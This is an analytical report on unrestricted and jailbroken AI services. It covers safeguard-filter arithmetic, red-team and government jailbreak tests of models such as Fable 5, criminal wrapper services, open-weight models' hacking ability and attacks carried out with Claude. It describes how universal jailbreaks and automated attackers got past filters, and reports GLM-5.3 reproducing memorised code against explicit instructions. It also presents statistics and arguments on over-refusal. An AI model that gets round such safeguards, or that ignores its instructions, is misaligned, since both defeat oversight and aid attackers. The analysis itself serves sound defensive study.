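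The filters on the next version, Fable 5.1, still had a wide margin because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic reports that they produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

A filter can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the requests it blocks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 99 of them. It also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

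In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, then:

Share of blocked requests that are harmful = dh / (dh + f(1 − h))

Better detection hardly helps. Even if the filter caught every harmful request, the share would still be about 1%. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference:

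| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked, per million | Harmful requests blocked | Share of blocks that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 99 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

Cunningham and colleagues' filter flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, so its false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. But it covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. Programmers often ask about software flaws, so a cybersecurity filter has many more chances to raise false alarms.

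In the first row, a provider that closed an account after every block would lose about 100 harmless customers for each harmful one. It can do better by looking for repeated flags. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a harmful purpose, and the provider checks three requests from each user with the same 99% and 1% rates. If the errors are independent, then among a million users the filter flags all three requests for about 97 of the 100 harmful users and only about one harmless user. In practice, the errors aren't independent, because someone who analyses malware for a living may trigger the filter with every request and would look just like an attacker.

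### When several layers fail together

The same arithmetic applies to missed attacks. If each of three safeguards misses 10% of attacks, and the misses are independent, an attack gets past all three only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Sharma and colleagues compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up.

Attacks get past every safeguard more often when the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose that 5% of attacks use a disguise that defeats all three safeguards, and each safeguard independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each one then misses about 10% of attacks overall, but about 5% get past all three, 50 times the 0.1% that would get through if all the misses were independent.

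Cunningham and colleagues found evidence of shared weaknesses when they compared the scores that different classifiers gave to the same jailbreak attempts. Two separate classifiers, both made from Anthropic's language models, agreed with each other more closely than chance would predict and more closely than either agreed with the probe. This suggests that they are less useful for catching each other's mistakes.

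Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers, because the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the classifier's than a second classifier's were. The combination with the probe also used less compute.

Attackers can also keep trying. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past every layer, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Providers that monitor usage can close an account before the attacker has made that many attempts, but a seller who can buy a replacement API key for $4, as Trim said he did, can afford to replace a few.

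### What testers got through

The worst failure is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found one for every system it had tested. But the effort required had risen sharply. AISI's experts compared two leading systems released six months apart. They got harmful biological answers from the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and a new method.

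Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One person appeared to succeed, but only because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filters had flagged an answer. The early version also refused too many ordinary requests. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the filters, and raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

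The table compares later tests by the effort spent and the broadest failure found. The first two rows concern weapons, and the others concern hacking.

| Filters | Testers | Effort | Broadest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two-stage filters, before the probe | Experts outside the bounty programme | "Substantial", with automated tools | Universal jailbreaks |
| The version with the probe | Bounty programme | 1,736 hours | One method that worked on most of eight questions |
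| Filters like Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | Public bounty programme | About 1,000 hours | Two methods, each for one fairly simple task |
| Filters like Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Five days to adapt an earlier method | A working exploit for the Firefox browser |
| Fable 5 | AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

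The probe's success in the second row is less certain than it looks. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation of filters. At the old rate, testers would find an average of about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Bounty programmes can also miss jailbreaks that determined experts find. No participant in the programme for the two-stage filters found a universal jailbreak, but the outside experts did. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

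Participants in the Fable 5 bounty programme couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back after a block. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5. Some of those tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

In one test, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, but only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. AISI was still extending its attack when Fable 5 went on sale.

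### The dispute over Fable 5

The Commerce Department cited urgent security concerns in its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

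Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few simple, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company said that every provider's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, so applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

The government published much less of its case. According to Lardinois in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the White House argued that Anthropic had put its consumer model ahead of safety. Anthropic's own documents contain evidence for the government's concern. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company considered too dangerous for general release, so the filters were the main barrier between the public and Mythos 5's abilities. AISI had already got past them for single questions.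 On June 30 Anthropic disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact missing from the company's first statement. Anthropic's categories list exploit development among the uses that the filters should block.

The company replied that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. This is strong evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers nothing new. The government may have been more worried that someone could have extended the method to harder targets, which the company's tests don't rule out.

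Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, because defenders were losing a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, said he thought the government had wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models and had used export controls to do it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

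The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic trained the new classifier. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old filters were already good, which supports the company's view of the jailbreak. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks.

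### A scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers add up scores on four axes:

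| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level results with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different tasks it works on | One flaw | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn a known method into an attack | Skilled work and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
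| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the method | Months of specialist work | Already public |

Reviewers can raise the final level if the scores seem too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that did so today would rate CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects it.

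The method from the Amazon report would probably also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things. The government could still have disputed the score for capability gain or argued for raising the level. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that supports its side of the dispute, though it makes sense to ask what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have.

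But this approach also makes one provider's failures look less serious when another provider's protection is weak. A jailbreak that gets a working exploit from Fable 5 scores zero if a criminal can already get the same exploit from a poorly protected model or from a downloaded model without refusals.

### What a wrapper's survival proves

A wrapper needs only one hosted model that is good enough for its customers and easy enough to jailbreak. AISI found that some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded, so more capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences. A seller can therefore look for a capable model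 whose provider has put less effort into defending it.

He may also never encounter a provider's best filters, because they cover only some subjects. AISI found jailbreaks much easier outside biology, and some models answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters don't cover scams that don't use malware, so a wrapper that writes fake invoices could keep working without bypassing them.

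The survival of a wrapper like Kriminal is therefore evidence about the model behind it and the subjects its customers ask about, but not much evidence about the best-protected models. Trim's security scanner doesn't show that Fable 5's filters failed either, because it used Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 was offline when he announced it. A wrapper that kept supplying Fable 5's most advanced hacking help for months, despite Anthropic's updates, would be much stronger evidence that the filters had failed. None of the criminal services whose backends investigators have named is known to do this.

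Strong filters, like a delayed or limited release, can still give defenders a head start that lasts until a less protected model becomes equally capable. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

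## How much do these services help people who mean harm?

An unrestricted model will attempt almost anything a customer asks for, but it may do the job badly. The first WormGPT ran on a model that was small even for 2023 and too weak to hack skillfully, even if it never refused a request. Refusal rates measure only whether a model answers. Measuring what a criminal gains also requires checking whether the answers work and whether the criminal could have got the same help elsewhere.

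### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a tool than with what was available anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes how criminals and spies used Claude, defines it similarly, as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. The company looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of attacks. In its simplest form:

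Uplift = result with the service − result with the best alternative

The answer depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose that a novice criminal tries to break into 100 small companies. The figures below are invented.

| What the novice uses | Successful break-ins | Uplift from switching to the paid service |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine and free hacking tools | 2 | 6 |
| A mainstream assistant that refuses some requests | 5 | 3 |
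| A free downloaded model with its refusals removed | 8 | 0 |
| A paid unrestricted service | 8 | – |

A seller would advertise everything a customer can do with the service, including what the customer could have done without it. A customer who could have installed a free model gains only convenience, while one who couldn't also gains new capabilities. A subscription therefore probably helps the least technical customers most, and they are also the easiest to cheat.

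A buyer can learn very little about uplift from a seller's demonstration, because the seller chooses the task and shows only the attempts that worked. If a model writes a working program in 12% of attempts, a seller who tries 20 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one success to film. A criminal can also try 20 times if he can test the results on his own computer, so a low success rate doesn't make a model harmless. But failed attempts against a live target may set off alarms.

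Independent tests are better evidence of what these products can do, but they also don't measure how much better a customer would do with the service than with an ordinary assistant. Neither Trend Micro's test of Xanthorox nor Sophos's test of Luciferus measured this. To do so, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use either the service or an ordinary assistant, give both groups the same tasks, and compare the results.

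Some kinds of harm require little ability from the model. Any current language model can write a threatening message or a fake invoice, so a mainstream model's refusal may be the only obstacle. Hacking requires a model that is skilled as well as willing to help, and testers have studied it in much more detail.

### GLM-5.2: willing but unreliable

A service built on a downloaded model can be no better than the best open-weight model available. In the summer of 2026 that was probably Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its general ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

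Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) gave a more favorable comparison of GLM-5.2 with two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But that comparison covered the model's ability to carry out long tasks as an agent with little supervision, not hacking in particular. Axios also reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run, which matters to an attacker who wants to run many agents at once.

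A model can be good at individual hacking tasks and still fail to complete an attack. The security company Irregular tests models on simulated attacks in which each stage depends on the one before. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often scouted the target or completed an early stage, but it never finished an attack. It also solved none of the open-ended research problems, although some of its partial work would have helped someone looking for real software flaws.

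Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. If an attack has five stages and a model has an 80% chance of completing each one, it finishes the whole attack about 33% of the time. At 95% per stage, it finishes about 77% of the time. A skilled criminal can step in when the model gets stuck, so a model that fails alone may still save him a lot of work, but a novice may not know how to fix the problem.

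GLM-5.2 seems to have had few refusals for a seller to remove. The non-profit SaferAI reported that the model, as released, refused none of the harmful requests SaferAI gave it.

### GLM-5.3: close to a model that Anthropic held back

GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August, got further. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's test of the model on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once. In those three, it used one compromised application to reach other systems on the network and extract the target data. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though closed models had been doing similar things since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

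Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on writing exploits for known browser flaws, and it succeeded in about 12% of attempts, according to Fasano and colleagues. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, a difference that chance could easily produce.

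The 12% is the share of attempts that succeeded, so it doesn't measure how many flaws the model could exploit. If, for example, the 410 attempts were ten tries at each of 41 flaws, the 50 successes could mean that the model exploited five flaws every time and the rest never, or that it exploited all 41 at least once. The second pattern would be much more useful to an attacker with time to keep trying. Exploits for known flaws also work only against people who haven't installed the fix, so the damage depends on how quickly people update their browsers.

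Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports two tests of exploit writing, which the table includes with the others.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistage simulated attacks | Irregular | None completed | 3 of 13 completed at least once | – |
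| Exploits for known browser flaws | Anthropic | – | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| ExploitBench | Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, with a six-hour limit | Z.ai | – | 130 tasks | Mythos 5: 247 tasks |

GLM-5.3 may be less useful to attackers for finding software flaws than its scores suggest. In a separate test, Irregular put flaws into open-source code and asked the model to find them. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what has changed. Pogorelec reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, although in some of them the model had already found the flaw. Memorisation wouldn't help an attacker in the same way with a flaw that has always been in a program, or with a company's private software, because the model would have no clean original to compare.

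GLM-5.3 also reproduced memorised code when Irregular had explicitly told it not to. A criminal might also find such a model awkward to use, for example if it accessed systems he had told it to avoid because they would reveal his presence.

The model refused none of Irregular's tasks, yet Fasano and colleagues needed simple techniques to get past its safeguards. The wording of the requests may explain the difference, because a simulated attack can look like an authorised security test, while other requests make a harmful purpose plain. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safeguards. Removing the safeguards may therefore add little for a hacker who presents himself as a tester, but more for someone who doesn't disguise what he wants.

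Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do. Anthropic benefits from that conclusion because it competes with the model's developer, but Irregular's results support the claim about the model's ability. CAISI supports it too, having called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can benefit from the same abilities. Z.ai released the model alongside a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek. Once a project fixes a vulnerability and users install the update, attackers can no longer exploit it.

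### What attackers did with Claude

Much of the detailed evidence from real attacks comes from Anthropic, which can examine what attackers send to its models. Its September 2026 threat report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Several of the cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One French-speaking affiliate ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys left in the code. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In a third case, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems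 in roughly three hours.

Anthropic also describes a group whose methods and targets resemble those of Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. This threatens one of the defenders' main advantages, which is that attackers normally have to spend time and money replacing malware once a security company learns to recognise it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

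Anthropic says that individuals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed judgement by investigators, who had no similar group working without AI for comparison. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so some of what its affiliates achieved reflects their own skill and contacts. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they show what uplift can look like at the high end but can't be used to estimate the average.

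The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most cybercrime, but that a private AI agent could help with many tasks at once. Such broad help could matter even if the model is not brilliant at any one task. If a model does half of a criminal's work ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% of the original time, because the other half takes as long as before. If the model speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the job takes only 19% of the original time. Anthropic similarly considers help throughout an attack a more pronounced risk than exploit development alone.

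The attackers in Anthropic's report did all this with ordinary Claude models, which have refusals, filters and monitoring. The company found no hacking with its Fable and Mythos models. Those models have stronger filters, which may be the reason, but Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers.

An unrestricted model might have given these attackers more time rather than skill. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. With a capable model on his own server, he would not have depended on a key that could stop working at any moment.

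The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated criminals may use open-weight models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the company's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

### Britain's warning

The best evidence about how cheap models have been used since GLM-5.3's release comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend against cyberattacks. Unlike a security company, it has no product to sell. It also hears from victims, so it can learn of attacks that didn't involve Anthropic's models.

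The NCSC's assessment changed quickly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September 2026, software companies were issuing security fixes at record rates but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expected attacks to grow because defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. On November 24, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by Chismon and two colleagues, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

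The attackers were using software designed for authorised security tests, which runs AI agents through an attack. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said that this software had made attacks faster and cheaper when combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers tried one weakness after another in an organisation's internet-facing systems. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold for later use.

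The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing he couldn't already use. Agents could still help him considerably by making attacks cheaper. Suppose a criminal has $1,000 to spend, each attempted break-in costs $50 in labour, and 5% succeed. He can afford 20 attempts and expects one success. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $5, he can afford 200 attempts and expects ten successes at the same success rate. Ordinary precautions still work, and if they cut that rate to 0.5%, he can expect only one success from the 200 attempts.

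This fits the agency's longer-term view. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts faster, larger and more efficient attacks but little change in attackers' goals. In an earlier forecast to 2027, the NCSC was almost certain that most attackers other than the best-equipped states would adapt commercial and open models instead of developing their own.

But the statement is stronger evidence about cheap access than about missing refusals. An unmodified open model may help an attacker, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's test, and resellers normally leave a model's refusals and filters intact. The NCSC mentions open models and resellers together, so its wording doesn't show how much either contributed. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, just before the rise began, but the timing doesn't prove that the model caused it. Attackers may also have been getting better at using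 agents with other models.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had been less worried in October. According to Blanco, Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The absence of cases was some evidence against an immediate catastrophe. But only 39 days had passed, and an attack run on a private server leaves no records with an AI provider. If outsiders could trace one in 20 such attacks to the model behind it, there would be about a 60% chance that ten serious attacks produced no public case.

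### What criminals think of the products

Criminals have mostly thought poorly of these services. Buyers in the Malla study complained of fraud, and the forum users in ReliaQuest's review preferred to misuse mainstream models.

Buyers' complaints on forums are good evidence that a product failed them, but the people who post there are a poor sample of criminals. Satisfied customers have little reason to tell competitors what works, and well-organised gangs may never post. Experienced hackers may also dismiss a tool that would help a beginner. The complaints are therefore better evidence of what was openly on sale than of what criminals could achieve with AI.

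Much of this evidence also predates the models that matter most. The Malla study collected its listings in 2022 and 2023. Five months before GLM-5.2 came out, Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no uncensored downloadable model matched Gemini. CAISI's comparison with a four-month-old Claude model suggests the gap had narrowed by the summer. A criminal who tried a downloaded model in 2024 and gave up might well get a different result with GLM-5.3.

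Some sellers still defraud buyers, even though the models have improved. Rapid7's 2026 survey describes criminal AI as volatile and "heavily exposed to hype", with some sellers charging inflated prices for repackaged public models. It also found that some services are useful, mainly because they are easy to use and work consistently. Rapid7's doubts are more credible because, as a security company, it would gain more from exaggerating the danger. The Russian study reported the same kind of repackaging in December 2026.

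### How much harm comes from unrestricted services?

An investigator would have to know that an attacker used an unrestricted service before attributing the attack to it. Counting the damage as uplift would also require showing that a mainstream assistant would have refused to help and that a free downloadable model wouldn't have worked as well.

The public evidence on criminal subscriptions rarely goes beyond the first of these. Researchers have documented advertisements and payments, as well as malicious code they requested themselves, but this evidence includes no identified victim of WormGPT, Xanthorox, Kriminal or Luciferus. These services have probably helped some people commit fraud or write malware. Their additional effect is probably small, because many are scams or wrappers and a customer who loses access to one can use a free model or jailbreak an ordinary one.

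Downloadable models have more potential to cause harm, especially since the release of GLM-5.3. The clearest indication comes from Anthropic's browser tests, in which Fable 5's filters flagged nearly every attempt to write an exploit, while GLM-5.3 produced a working one in about 12% of its attempts. That is a real gain for an attacker who can't get past Fable 5's filters, but a smaller one for someone who can get the same exploit from a less protected hosted model.

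That gain comes mostly from the release of a capable open-weight model with weak refusals, and partly from the people who remove those refusals and sell the result. Hosting also helps customers who can't afford the hardware GLM-5.3 needs. Nobody has published figures that separate these contributions in real attacks.

Attackers' mistakes may eventually provide some evidence. The French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate left the address of one of his servers exposed, along with several access credentials. Police who seize a server like that could find out which model the attacker used, whether somebody had removed its refusals, and what he had asked it to do.

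## Who has a lawful use for a model that does not refuse?

Security testers, content moderators and novelists can all have lawful reasons to ask for text that a mainstream assistant won't write, and the makers of unrestricted models say they serve such people. In *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models, gives four arguments for such models: people have different values, refusals obstruct legitimate work, a computer should obey its owner, and anyone who wants to train a model in their own values needs to start from one that doesn't have somebody else's. He still thinks popular public chatbots should resist questions about making bombs or drugs.

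### Work that filters block

Security professionals complain that safeguards block their legitimate work, and Anthropic largely agrees. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Some of that work is defensive even though it looks like an attack. For example, a software company with a long list of suspected flaws can write working exploits to find out which of them an attacker could use. Scientific American reported that Cloudflare tested Claude Mythos Preview on its own systems, where the model could write code to check whether flaws were exploitable. Mozilla used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, then fixed them.

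Anthropic's filters can also block malware analysts' questions, because asking how a virus hides can look much like asking for help hiding one.

Moderation teams need harmful text in bulk to train classifiers to detect it. Anthropic, for example, trained its filters on examples written by a language model, but a smaller company may have no suitable model of its own. Abliteration.ai offers labelled examples that other models refuse to write on its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. The page's demonstration is less persuasive because it shows 10,000 customer conversations about refunds and billing, which any mainstream assistant would write.

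Researchers who study refusal also need models without it. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre supported by the US government, told NPR that law enforcement might also use a modified model to simulate possible attacks.

Hardly any of these people need a model that agrees to everything. A malware analyst has no use for advice on nerve agents, and a team collecting racist abuse doesn't need exploits. Mozilla and Cloudflare got their results from a model that Anthropic supplied to selected organisations, so their experience supports blocking fewer of defenders' requests, not publishing an unrestricted model.

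A lawful user may struggle to find a model that answers freely in one subject but still refuses in others. A provider can switch off a single filter for a customer, while people who modify downloaded models usually try to remove as many refusals as they can. A user without an exception from a provider may therefore have to choose between a model that refuses too often and one that almost never refuses.

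### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Researchers measure how often a model wrongly refuses by giving it a set of harmless requests and counting the share it declines. The result depends heavily on which requests are in the set. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmless requests that mention a dangerous subject and none of the others. If one in 200 of an ordinary user's requests mentions such a subject, the model refuses one request in 1,000. If half of a malware analyst's requests do, it refuses one in ten. An ordinary user who calls refusals rare and an analyst who calls the model useless can therefore both be describing the same model accurately.

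Some of the clearest figures concern political speech. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI would write flyers and poems criticising governments and their leaders. The board's *An Export We Don’t Want* lists the places chosen for the test. The board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about speech, considers such criticism protected under international human rights law, and so considers refusals to write it wrongful.

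| Government or leader to criticise | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, the United States | 14% |
| Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey | 34% |

The researchers sent their requests from Australia to computers mostly in the United States, so Thai law didn't apply. But Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer about the king. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The board doesn't know what caused the difference and used only a small number of prompts. It also warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain its behaviour.

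Even a 14% refusal rate is high for lawful speech, though a customer can try another model. If three models each refused 34% of requests independently, all three would refuse the same request only about 4% of the time. Their refusals are probably not independent, because developers use similar data and methods. Someone using an app built on a single model may not be able to switch.

Other subjects are harder to judge. Anthropic's figure of under 5% for Fable 5 includes correct blocks and covers many sessions that had nothing to do with security. In *Guardrails Under Test*, models often declined terrorism-related requests even when the user said they were for research. Some of those refusals were probably right, since a terrorist could say the same.

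Removing refusals would solve only part of the problem the Oversight Board found. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study of 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia, distinguishes "hard censorship", such as a refusal or an error message, from "soft censorship", an answer that leaves out or plays down something important. Refusal removal targets only the first. The board also asked models whether people should protest against particular governments. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often citing the danger. Removing a model's refusals may not change that advice.

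### Fiction, ownership and privacy

Hartford's example from fiction is *Game of Thrones*. A novelist may need characters who rape, torture and murder, and Hartford says many models won't help write them. He also defends erotic role-play as a legal use, whether or not other people approve of it. His argument is hard to dispute for adults writing about imaginary people. But a model can write sex and violence in a story and still refuse to write working ransomware.

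He also argues more broadly from ownership that a model on its owner's computer should do what the owner wants, as a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife do. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool for removing refusals, similarly compares AI to a search engine. He told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals simply turns a model into "an answering machine".

Ownership is a good reason to let people change software on their own machines, at least when nobody else is affected. It is a poor defence of hosted services, which run on the seller's computers. Hartford's own view that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions also counts against companies that sell unrestricted models through a web page.

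The comparison with a search engine leaves out how a chatbot talks. Hunter described modified models with a "bubbly persona" that called plans for a bomb a great idea. He worries most about users with no other social contact, because such a model might encourage them.

Privacy is a separate reason to avoid mainstream services. Erik Voorhees, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, launched Venice.ai in 2024 with a promise not to store users' questions. Axios (2024) reported that the computers producing the answers also don't receive the user's identity. A lawyer with a confidential case, or a patient with an embarrassing illness, may want that protection without wanting help to commit a crime. Either could get it by running an ordinary open-weight model that still refuses on their own computer. Privacy is a stronger argument for unrestricted models when someone needs both confidentiality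 and fewer refusals, because providers usually relax their filters only for customers who let them keep records.

### Who should decide what a model may say?

When Hartford wrote his essay, developers were training many open models on ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, so OpenAI's choices spread to models it hadn't made. Hartford thought those choices reflected American popular culture and a liberal bias. He wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other group to have their own model.

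Voorhees puts the objection in terms of power. In an interview with Chris (2025), he called for a "separation of mind and state", modelled on the separation of church and state, and argued that no group should have a monopoly over intelligence. When Chris asked how Venice balanced free speech with ethical use, Voorhees objected to the assumption that there is a correct middle ground between them. Weidmann complains that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will last forever.

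The Oversight Board's results give these objections some support, since the models were least willing to criticise the governments that punish criticism. *The other side of AI safety*, by Ball and Hackemann of LMU Munich, makes the related argument that developers can use the methods that block dangerous content to block legitimate information as well.

But differences in values are a reason to build models with different values, and Hartford's groups disagree much more about politics, religion and sex than about ransomware. He partly acknowledges this, because he sees an unrestricted model as a starting point to which each group can add its own rules. But people can also download the model and add no rules.

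Some of the advocates' worries also have narrower remedies. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests and to tell users when a law, a company policy or official pressure has affected an answer. This would expose political refusals without removing refusals about weapons. But this depends on the companies cooperating, whereas someone with a downloaded model can remove the refusal without their help.

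### People who never agreed to the risk

Anyone who publishes an unrestricted model supplies both novelists and extortionists. Hartford tells his readers that they are responsible for how they use a model's answers. That is fair to lawful users, but it doesn't help a victim whose attacker the police can't identify.

Even a very small share of criminals can do more damage than the benefit to everybody else. Suppose a free model saves 100,000 lawful users $20 worth of time each and helps ten criminals do an extra $300,000 of damage each. About 99.99% of the users are lawful, but the damage comes to $3 million and the benefit to $2 million. The victims also bear the damage without getting any of the benefit. These numbers are invented, and with one criminal instead of ten the benefit would be much larger than the damage.

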